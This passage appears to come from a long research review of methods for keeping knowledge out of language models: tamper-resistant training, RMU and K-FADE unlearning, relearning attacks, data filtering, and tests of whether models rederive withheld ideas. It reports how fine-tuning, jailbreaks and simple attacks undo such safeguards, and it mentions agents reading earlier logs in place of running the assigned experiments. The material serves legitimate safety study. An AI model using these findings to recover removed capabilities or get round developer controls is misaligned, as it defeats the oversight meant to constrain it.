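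a × (average safety loss after simulated training of θ) + b × (loss of ordinary ability in θ),

where a and b set the balance. As in unlearning, the second term keeps the method from succeeding by ruining the model.

TAR made refusal modestly more durable. On average across five kinds of further training, the TAR version of Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 63.9 percent of test requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary refusal-trained version. Before that training, it scored 6.3 on a conversation test, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. TAR did much better at keeping hazardous knowledge suppressed, though early claims for that version were too strong. The original paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of further training, while a revised version claims hundreds.

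Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, independently tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal response to harmful requests towards noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that both defences could fail when they repeated nearly the same tests with different random seeds, and that other small changes to the set-up could also change the results drastically. They tested only the knowledge version of TAR, because TAR's developers had reported an "only marginal" benefit for refusal.

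Comparing defences on a single training run can be misleading. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with the paper's own defence, BECON, by measuring harmfulness after further training. In one set-up, RepNoise scored 15.7 with the first random seed, better than BECON's 27.5. With two other seeds it scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed close to 25. A steadier defence is more useful even when its best result is worse, because a developer cannot control how chance affects somebody else's training. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) introduced a shared set of tests for such defences in *TamperBench*.

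SEAM, a newer defence, is designed to shape a model's parameters so that any training step towards harmful behaviour also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). Kuo and colleagues found that simple, well-known attacks could still draw harmful answers from models protected by TAR or SEAM.

These defences mainly address deliberate retraining, so a developer worried about its own updates would need to adapt them. It could simulate its planned updates instead of harmful ones. But it could not simulate updates nobody has thought of yet, and TAR protected less reliably against some kinds of training that differed from those it simulated. According to the online essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, the largest advance in resistance came from a 2025 project that left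 dangerous material out of the training data.

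## Does removed or withheld knowledge return with further training?

Knowledge that developers remove from a finished model usually comes back after a little further training, because most removal methods hide it without erasing it. If developers instead withhold the knowledge from the start, the model acquires it much more slowly, because it has to learn it for the first time.

Refusal training leaves knowledge in the model, where fine-tuning can uncover it. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge, and data filtering aims to prevent the model from learning it at all. If these methods succeed, relearning (the return of unlearned knowledge after further training) should take roughly as much training as learning the subject for the first time.

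### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which other unlearning methods are often compared against.

Developers who use RMU need two collections of text. The forget text covers the unwanted subject and might consist of biology papers, while the retain text covers other things and might consist of Wikipedia articles. The developers keep a frozen copy of the original model, choose one of its layers, and draw a random vector that stays the same throughout. Training then repeats three steps:

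1. The model reads some forget text, and the training procedure measures how far its activations at the chosen layer are from a fixed point along the random vector.
2. The model reads some retain text, and the procedure measures how far its activations have moved from those of the frozen copy.
3. The procedure adds the two measurements, giving the second a chosen weight, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the total. Adjusting only the chosen layer and the two before it is enough in practice.

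The total is

L = (average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget text) + α × (average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain text).

Here t is a token, h(t) is the list of activations the model in training produces for t at the chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the frozen copy's list. The random vector is u, its scaling factor is c, and the chosen weight is α. The notation ‖·‖² denotes the squared distance between two lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

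The layers after the chosen one normally build an answer from the activations they receive. After RMU, those activations form much the same meaningless pattern for any text on the unwanted subject, so the layers have little information to use. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, measured the effect on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. RMU cut its score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.3 to 30.4 percent, where guessing would score 25, while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.4 to 57.5 percent. RMU also made the model produce gibberish in a small share of replies to everyday instructions, and the most affected texts tended to mention viruses or hacking.

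*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that nobody can tell from the altered parameters what RMU has changed. Researchers therefore have to infer from a model's behaviour whether the knowledge is gone.

### Hidden or removed

*The WMDP Benchmark* tested for leftover knowledge by training probes on the activations of models treated with an early version of its method. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, which seemed to show that the method did more than mask the information. Deeb and Roger (2024) replied in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes can miss information stored in the parameters. Probes on RMU models also scored poorly, yet jailbreaks could still extract the information from them.

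They proposed a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the answer (1948), the parameters should hold no trace of which year was right. Had the true answer been 1949, they would look the same apart from chance variation. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ stands for the parameters after the original training, U(θ) for the parameters after unlearning, and Y for the correct answer. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

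Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. A model that had lost those 157 facts should still have been guessing, so a higher score would mean that it had kept the knowledge and that retraining had made it accessible again. In an online essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that retraining should make the model "try" to answer, which doesn't help if the knowledge is gone.

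They summarised the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on the same facts after the same retraining).

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Llama-3.1-8B correctly dated 68.4 percent of a set of twentieth-century events. RMU lowered this to 33.0 percent, and retraining on other events raised it to 64.3 percent. The recovery rate is about 64.3 ÷ 68.4, or 94 percent. This is approximate because the paper gives the original model's score only without retraining.

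A model that had lost all the tested knowledge and was guessing among four options would still score 25 percent, which is a recovery rate of 37 percent. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the model in this example recovered (64.3 − 25) ÷ (68.4 − 25), or 91 percent.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88 percent for every method they tested, including RMU and a form of gradient ascent. That figure applies to facts learned in pretraining, and to unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. Unlearning looked more robust when the facts were invented birthdays they had just taught the model by fine-tuning. Many unlearning experiments use recently taught facts, often about invented authors, so their results may overstate how durable unlearning would be for real knowledge.

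Recovery tests can also overstate how much knowledge survived unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so part of the apparent recovery may be new learning. Training on facts independent of the ones tested guards against this, as long as they really are independent. An online post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports that only 40 to 47 percent of recovered answers on WMDP looked genuine, while the rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. This gives good reason to doubt that the full ability returns, but a model that picks the right option far more often than chance must still get the information from somewhere.

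The "unthinking" method applies the same push towards noise to the chain of thought, so RMU's record suggests that retraining would undo it too.

### Why the knowledge returns so easily

Retraining a model on some unlearned facts can restore others because unlearning changes the model in much the same way for all of them. Xiao and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the text it was meant to forget, and ranked directions by how much the activations varied along each one. A few directions, which many texts share, accounted for most of the variation, while the many remaining directions carried more of what was specific to each text.

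Gradient ascent mainly moved the activations along the dominant directions. Retraining then reversed those movements, often by more than 90 percent, but reversed movements along the minor directions much less. With a simplified model of training, they derived an approximate rule:

share recovered along a direction ≈ 1 − exp(−k × σ² × T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and k is a positive constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has undone 95 percent of the change along the first, it has undone only about 3 percent along the second.

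This suggests confining unlearning to the minor directions. The proposed method, minor component unlearning, subtracts the dominant part of the activations before calculating the forget loss, so unlearning mostly avoids the directions that retraining easily reverses. On its own, the method helped RMU only a little in two of three tests. For example, accuracy on biology questions after retraining was 48.7 percent with it and 49.8 percent without it.

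It did much better in combination with two earlier techniques. One pushes the outputs of certain internal components away from their original direction, and the other removes dominant directions from each training update. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten subject, in percent:

| Subject | Original model | After RMU | RMU, then retraining | After the combined method | Combined method, then retraining |
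|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

After the combined method and retraining, the biology score was close to guessing. The general knowledge score was about 64 or 65 percent, compared with 65.1 percent originally, whereas RMU lowered it to between 45.5 and 56.8 percent. Much of this protection came from the earlier techniques, which held the biology score to 29.7 percent after retraining even without the new one. To check that the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues also tried subtracting the same number of middle-ranking or random directions, and both protected the model less well.

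The 88 percent figure therefore no longer describes the best methods. But under the approximate rule, knowledge hidden along minor directions still returns, but slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited retraining could not reliably rebuild the minor directions, because the signals from different examples would cancel out. Both arguments assume that training changes the model only slightly, but a system that its developers improved for years would change a great deal.

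*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to mid-2026. None of the three families of methods it reviews made a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted material. Ren and colleagues class RMU as a method meant only to suppress knowledge, so its poor record is less surprising than that of methods designed to remove knowledge.

### Reapplying the unlearning

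If unlearning does not last, a developer can repeat it after every update. McKinney and colleagues found a cheap way to do this using their own method, K-FADE, which changes the parameters in a few large steps. Each step has the form

new θ = θ + η·G⁻¹·g.

θ is the current set of parameters, and g is the direction that most quickly makes the forget text less probable. G is a matrix that measures how strongly parameter changes would alter the model's output on retain text, and η sets the step size. Multiplying g by the inverse, G⁻¹, shrinks the changes that would disturb other subjects and enlarges those that would not. The full matrix would be far too big to store, so the method uses an approximation.

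K-FADE lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 30.1 percent, about the same as RMU did. By the paper's measure, it disturbed the model's replies to everyday instructions a little over half as much as RMU. But nearly all the lost performance returned after 200 steps of fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore RMU-treated models to their original scores. K-FADE held up better against Wikipedia text, but training on biology papers undid its effect.

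The developer can save the difference between the parameters before and after unlearning, then add it to the updated model:

repaired model = updated model + (unlearned model − original model).

Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0, unlearning lowers it to 1.7, and a later update to the original model raises it to 2.4. The repair adds the unlearning change to the updated value, giving 2.4 + (1.7 − 2.0) = 2.1, which keeps both changes. This repair restored some of the forgetting even in models that had just trained on the forget text, and it worked better with K-FADE than with the other methods tested.

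This is a practical answer to relearning for a company that controls its model and tests each version before release. It is less suitable for a ban on thinking about certain agents. Someone has to keep control of the parameters and remember to make the repair, and the system has its old knowledge back whenever it runs between an update and the repair. A saved difference also can't simply be applied to a successor with a different design, because the two sets of parameters would not correspond.

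### Withholding knowledge from the start

The natural standard for forgetting is a model that never saw the material. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared unlearned image classifiers with this standard. Relearning restored the unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten images, but models trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50 percent.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the same idea in language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens and tried to filter out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a larger language model to list key terms from 24,453 papers on such subjects. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of midtraining documents. The milder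 filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it used a classifier to keep harmless documents and removed 4.96 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

They also had to fix the test, because a model could score 46 percent on the original WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they had the model assess each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not noticeably hurt their performance on unrelated subjects.

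O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, which is closer to a developer's ordinary updates. The filtered models' knowledge of the subject did not change, while circuit breaking, another method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working.

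By the paper's own account, 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The 300 million tokens are also less than 0.1 percent of the models' original training data. A shortage of good teaching material may be the larger obstacle to restoring the knowledge, because the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. The models were also weak by current standards. Even the unfiltered model scored only just over 50 percent on the original biology test, so the filters had fairly little knowledge to withhold.

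A developer who relies on filtering must also filter everything the model trains on later. The filtered models stayed ignorant after training on Wikipedia text because it taught them little about the subject, but an ordinary update with new web text might include the documents that the developer had filtered out.

### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

Filtering does not stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They could still read and reason about facts they lacked, so a model with a search tool could look up much of what its developers had withheld.

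Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with the processing of such text, whatever its source. Models with both protections failed to answer correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. But no combination of protections worked when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model on the subject.

This weakness matters more for acausal extortion than for biology. Answering a biologist's question about a virus may require dozens of exact details, whereas one paragraph is enough to explain how a distant superintelligence might threaten an AI. A user could supply that paragraph, or the AI could find it in a document. The AI might also write it itself, since a reasoning model can use what it has already written in its chain of thought.

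### Finer ways to withhold a subject

Removing whole documents is crude because an article on gardening may contain two sentences about disease, and a filter must either discard the article or let those sentences through. Small fragments can teach a model a good deal. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A small classifier judged each token in context, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computing. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, masks the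 loss and also replaces each medical token with a neutral placeholder, so the model never sees it.

One study compared models trained on data with medical content filtered out against unfiltered models, at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with medical tokens removed. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but did not noticeably affect subjects further from medicine.

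Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many. The advantage of filtering over RMU grew with model size. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training, whichever method was used. If that trend continued, a very capable system would need comparatively little fine-tuning to catch up on a withheld subject.

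Both kinds of filtering depend on finding the unwanted text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a method that tolerates more mistakes in finding it. They confine the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the model, which they delete after training by setting its parameters to zero. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other internal units for that knowledge. Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject could change only the reserved parameters. For some of the text known to be harmless, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model as usual on the remaining text, which might include unwanted material that nobody had spotted.

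Unwanted text that had escaped the labelling still mostly changed the reserved parameters. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are tiny.

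They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, removed its knowledge of biology, and measured how much biology text it took to bring that knowledge back:

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
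| Confining biology to reserved parameters, then deleting them | 350 | 92 million |

The ordinary model's training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. The last two models needed about two-thirds as much text to relearn the subject, which is close to learning it from scratch. The new method made training about 5 or 6 percent less efficient, and Shilov and colleagues expect it to have the same weakness as filtering when a prompt supplies the information.

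### Declining an unfamiliar subject

A developer who withholds a subject from training may still want the model to decline questions about it instead of inventing answers. This could be difficult, because a model might need to know about a subject to recognise questions about it. Earlier work found that reducing the amount of toxic language in training data made models worse at identifying it.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

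They suggest that the model with removal had an easier task because it only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Another experiment supports this. Probes on the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could apparently recognize medical text without understanding much of it.

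This partly avoids the need for a detector that contains a description of the forbidden subject, because a model could stop whenever a subject is unfamiliar. That signal is crude, since such a model could not easily decline one unfamiliar subject while discussing another.

### Facts and ideas

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests than against knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, that comes from a small share of the training documents, and fails for general tendencies that a model can show without any specific knowledge. Their hypothesis fits the evidence from medicine and biology well.

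The idea of a distant superintelligence that makes threats combines common concepts, such as prediction, threat and copy, and is neither a body of precise facts nor a general tendency. Developers could probably find and remove most of the documents that discuss acausal extortion by name, because there are few of them. But a filter that removed every text about the underlying concepts would remove much of the training data. If the filter left those texts in, the model would still learn the concepts and might be able to combine them into the idea.

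Later training would also affect the two cases differently. A model that has never read about a particular virus stays ignorant of it until somebody supplies the details, so a developer can keep it ignorant by leaving those details out of later training data. With acausal extortion, even training on acceptable subjects, such as negotiation or game theory, could bring the model closer to the idea. Unfamiliarity would also be a poor warning sign, because a problem about distant superintelligences can be stated entirely in familiar words.

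Even the test for hidden knowledge would be hard to apply to acausal extortion. Deeb and Roger can tell recall from new learning because nobody can work out the date of one event from the dates of others. The arguments about acausal extortion support one another, so a model retrained on half of them might work out the rest. A rise in its score on the other half would not show whether it had remembered those arguments or worked them out, and either would break a ban on modelling such agents.

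## Can a model work out an idea it was never taught?

Strong models can work out an idea they were never taught, at least when a problem leads them to it. In 2026, frontier models solved open problems in mathematics, so they must have worked out answers that no training text contained. It is less clear whether a model would form a major new concept when nothing in its task called for one, because the direct tests have used small, weak models.

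A model could arrive at an idea it was never taught by piecing together a hidden fact from clues scattered through its training data, deriving a result from premises or a problem that somebody supplies, or coming up with a new concept unprompted. Success at one of these is poor evidence about the others. For example, recognising a familiar city from its location takes no new concept, and a very long proof can start from axioms everybody accepts.

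### Piecing together scattered clues

A developer could delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leave indirect evidence of it in other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact from such evidence. The paper calls this out-of-context reasoning because the clues appear only in the training data, not in the prompt.

In one experiment, researchers gave Paris, Tokyo and three other large cities meaningless names. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between these cities and known ones, using about 5,000 examples for each renamed city. No example said that "City 50337" was Paris, but together the examples contained enough information to identify it. A distance from Sydney puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, a distance from a second city narrows this to at most two points, and a third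 distance usually picks out one of them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, and added noise so that the model could not match the distances to figures it had memorised.

After training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without a chain of thought or any distances in the prompt. In other tasks, models estimated a coin's bias after training on single flips, and wrote out a function's definition after training on pairs of inputs and outputs. In one task the hidden rules had no name, and the models still did better than the paper's baseline.

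Inferences like these would be hard to police because they happen during training and leave no written reasoning to read. They were also unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and smaller models struggled with complex structures, though GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the paper compared them. The clues were far denser than in ordinary data, because the researchers fine-tuned only on clues, with up to 32,000 for a single question. Clues that a developer overlooked would be spread among a vast number of unrelated documents.

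The model also already knew Paris well. It had to work out which familiar city the new label referred to, which is easier than inferring something it had no concept of. For acausal extortion, the comparable question is whether a model that knows about threats, predictions and simulations would combine them after reading many documents that each touch on one of them. The experiments don't settle this, because their clues were all evidence for one definite answer.

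### Removing an idea and asking for it again

Testing whether a model can derive a result requires one that the model doesn't already remember, which is hard to find when the model has read much of the web. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making the model unlearn a known result first. The tester picks a result T, such as a theorem or an algorithm, and lists its "forget-closure", which covers every statement of T, all paraphrases, the intermediate results that imply it, and the chains of reasoning that lead to it. The tester then makes the model unlearn the whole closure, checks that none of it remains, and gives the model only permitted axioms and tools. If the model produces T again, in a form that a proof checker or hidden tests accept, it has derived T without recalling it.

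The hard part is deciding where the closure ends. If it is too small, the model can recall T from something left behind, and if it is too large, it removes premises that anyone would need. Yang ran no experiments but suggested starting with KMP, an algorithm that finds a word in a long text without rereading any of it. When a partial match fails, KMP uses a small table, calculated from the word alone, to determine how much of the match it can keep.

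Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, carried out a version of this test on 20 well-known algorithms, including KMP. They used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained the model to stop revealing it, then set programming problems with time limits that called for an equally fast method. The model could run code, and a second copy of it gave feedback on failed attempts. The model made 128 attempts at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in words. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for the two models that reason before answering:

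| Algorithm | Purpose | Qwen3-4B: no hint | General hint | Step by step | Gemma-4-12B: no hint | General hint | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Find the run of numbers with the largest sum | 96.1 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Dijkstra | Find the shortest route | 55.5 | 70.3 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| KMP | Find a word in a text | 0.0 | 15.6 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 85.9 |
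| Strassen | Multiply tables of numbers quickly | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 20 | | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the models recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms between them, although the two reasoning models had solved nearly all the problems before unlearning. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming site rates as fairly easy, and no model recovered any of the 6 that it rates as harder.

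Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because any leftover memory would raise them. Gemma still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm on about a quarter of the test questions, so some memory clearly remained, and its 88 percent rate may partly reflect recall.

The rates could also be too low. The training started from refusal-like answers and then rewarded readable replies that didn't reveal the algorithm, so it resembles training in topic avoidance more than erasure. A model trained this way may fail because it avoids a solution it could have found. It may also have lost some general ability. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82 to 68 percent, and one version, which had unlearned one of the harder algorithms, scored 46 percent. Step-by-step hints, which included the idea itself, restored much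 of the performance on the programming problems, so the models could still write the programs once they had the idea.

A second experiment in the paper shows that blocking an algorithm's name makes a model's knowledge of it harder to access, but seldom inaccessible. Zhao and colleagues stopped four reasoning models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, from writing words that belong to an algorithm's name. They left the parameters unchanged, so the models' knowledge was intact. Success fell by an average of 23 percentage points, but the models still solved at least one problem for 92.5 percent of the algorithms, compared with 98.8 percent before.

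After several failures, the unlearned models also wrote less and considered fewer ideas, and some attributed their failures to the testing software. Feedback raised the small Qwen model's average success from 20.5 to 30.1 percent, but it recovered the same number of algorithms. Models of this size are weak by current standards, so their failure to reinvent KMP is weak evidence about what a frontier model would do.

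An agent with tools may look an idea up instead of working it out. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes agents asked to discover the rules of a simulated world by running experiments. The agents sometimes tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead, when those were visible.

### Describing a discovery without its name

Another way to limit recall is to present the problem behind a discovery without its solution. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,214 papers accepted by ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. One model turned each paper's abstract into a problem statement, another proposed a solution, and critic models sent back weak drafts. An automated judge then counted a proposal as a success if it was feasible and solved the problem, and as a rediscovery if it matched the published method.

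The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70 to 74 percent of the problems, depending on which critic it worked with, and rediscovered the published method on 17 to 19 percent. On a problem about storing hierarchical data, it arrived at the published paper's central idea, moving a known type of memory network into a curved space. On a problem about speeding up AI agents, it suggested only ordinary speed-ups, while the published solution borrowed a technique from computer processors, which predict upcoming work and start it early. Mishra and colleagues conclude that models do well within familiar methods and fail when a solution requires bringing an idea from one field into another.

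The success rate is less certain than it looks, because nobody built or tested the proposals. When a different model judged them, the best rate rose from 74 to 84 percent. Twenty researchers also compared proposals with published solutions to newer problems. In 73.5 percent of the comparisons where they had a preference, they thought the model's proposal was more likely to solve the problem, but they agreed with one another only weakly.

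Given only the problem, the model reached the particular idea that the researchers had left out almost one time in five. Mishra and colleagues present this rate as low, which it is as a measure of whether models merely repeat known work, but it would be high as a rate of lapses in topic avoidance. Some of the rediscoveries may be memory, since a few of the papers could have been public before the model's training ended. Most of the papers were also ordinary advances in a field the model knows well. A workshop abstract by Mishra and colleagues describes a more ambitious version, which turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical vocabulary, but it gives no success rates.

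Famous discoveries are a poor test of whether a model can work out an idea if the model can still recognise them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model had to choose which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein did with equations that the physicist Hendrik Lorentz already had. It chose correctly in 87 percent of trials with the original names, but in only 48 percent when the researchers had replaced them, about the 50 percent expected from guessing.

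Relativity was the exception. The model scored 100 percent on it in both conditions, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory even when the symbols are renamed. On the other four episodes, the model was right only about 35 percent of the time without names. The test is small, with 12 trials per episode, but it suggests that a model can seem to understand why one theory is better when it has only memorized which one won.

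### Models that have read only old text

A researcher could also tell a modern model to behave as if it were 1900. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge only indirectly connected to the question. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. In principle this is the cleanest test, because the model was never trained on later knowledge.

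In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Testing talkie cannot answer this, because its training text extends 15 years past the discovery. For a model with talkie's cutoff, they suggest using later inventions as tests, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

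Levine and colleagues' published test of new abilities is more modest. They gave models trained on old text some example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and allowed 100 tries at each new problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. One prompt contained a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers take this as a hint that the model understood inverse functions. They also report that performance improved slowly with model size.

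Machina Mirabilis, a project that trained models called GPT-1900 on text from before 1900, comes closer to testing for a scientific leap. Its model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better. But the model is given the observation and has to say why the old physics fails to explain it, whereas Einstein also had to come up with a replacement, the idea that light comes in packets. The choice of observations also relies on hindsight, because the project's developers knew which puzzles of the 1890s would turn out to matter.

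Later knowledge also leaks into these models. talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list his New Deal laws, and give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though Levine and colleagues filtered its training text with a classifier designed to catch anachronisms. They say such leaks can come from misdated modern documents, or from introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 model was also trained on some text written after 1900, so the project trained a separate line of models without that text.

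Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions with TypewriterLM, the 7.24-billion-parameter model described in *A Language Model from 1913*. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from the scanned books, and note that an earlier model of nineteenth-century London still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". To guard against leaks during fine-tuning, they limited TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common function words. By contrast, talkie learned to hold a conversation partly from the judgements of a modern Claude model. Even with these precautions, they say that removing every leak is difficult.

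These leaks suggest that filtering may fail to withhold an idea from a model. A cutoff date is about as clear a rule for excluding text as a developer could use, yet text about the New Deal still got through. Text that bears on distant superintelligences can't be identified by its date, so a filter would have to recognise it by its meaning.

Historical models are much weaker than modern ones, so their failures are poor evidence about what a frontier model could discover. On a set of easy school science questions, Luo and colleagues report scores of 36.7 percent for GPT-1900, 43.3 percent for TypewriterLM and 55.8 percent for talkie, compared with 77.4 percent for a modern Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. On a harder set, GPT-1900 scored 23.9 percent, about the same as guessing. Some questions may assume later knowledge, but that doesn't fully explain the low scores, because scanning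 old books also introduces errors into the training text. Levine and colleagues found that training on such text was only 30 percent as efficient as training on clean human transcriptions, or 70 percent after simple corrections.

### Can language models make conceptual leaps?

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models could not have invented general relativity, however much they had read. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising, and Zahavy thinks language models lack it.

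Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction alone could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and Newton's theory of gravity got almost nothing wrong. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet, so a system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction lacked a crucial premise, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Einstein reached it by imagining a person in free fall who feels no gravity. Zahavy infers that a machine would need something like this physical imagination, perhaps in the form of a simulated world in which it can act.

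Zahavy thinks that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and that one searching the literature of the time could have noticed the conflict between Maxwell's equations for light and Newton's absolute time. But he denies that it could have produced the new assumptions.

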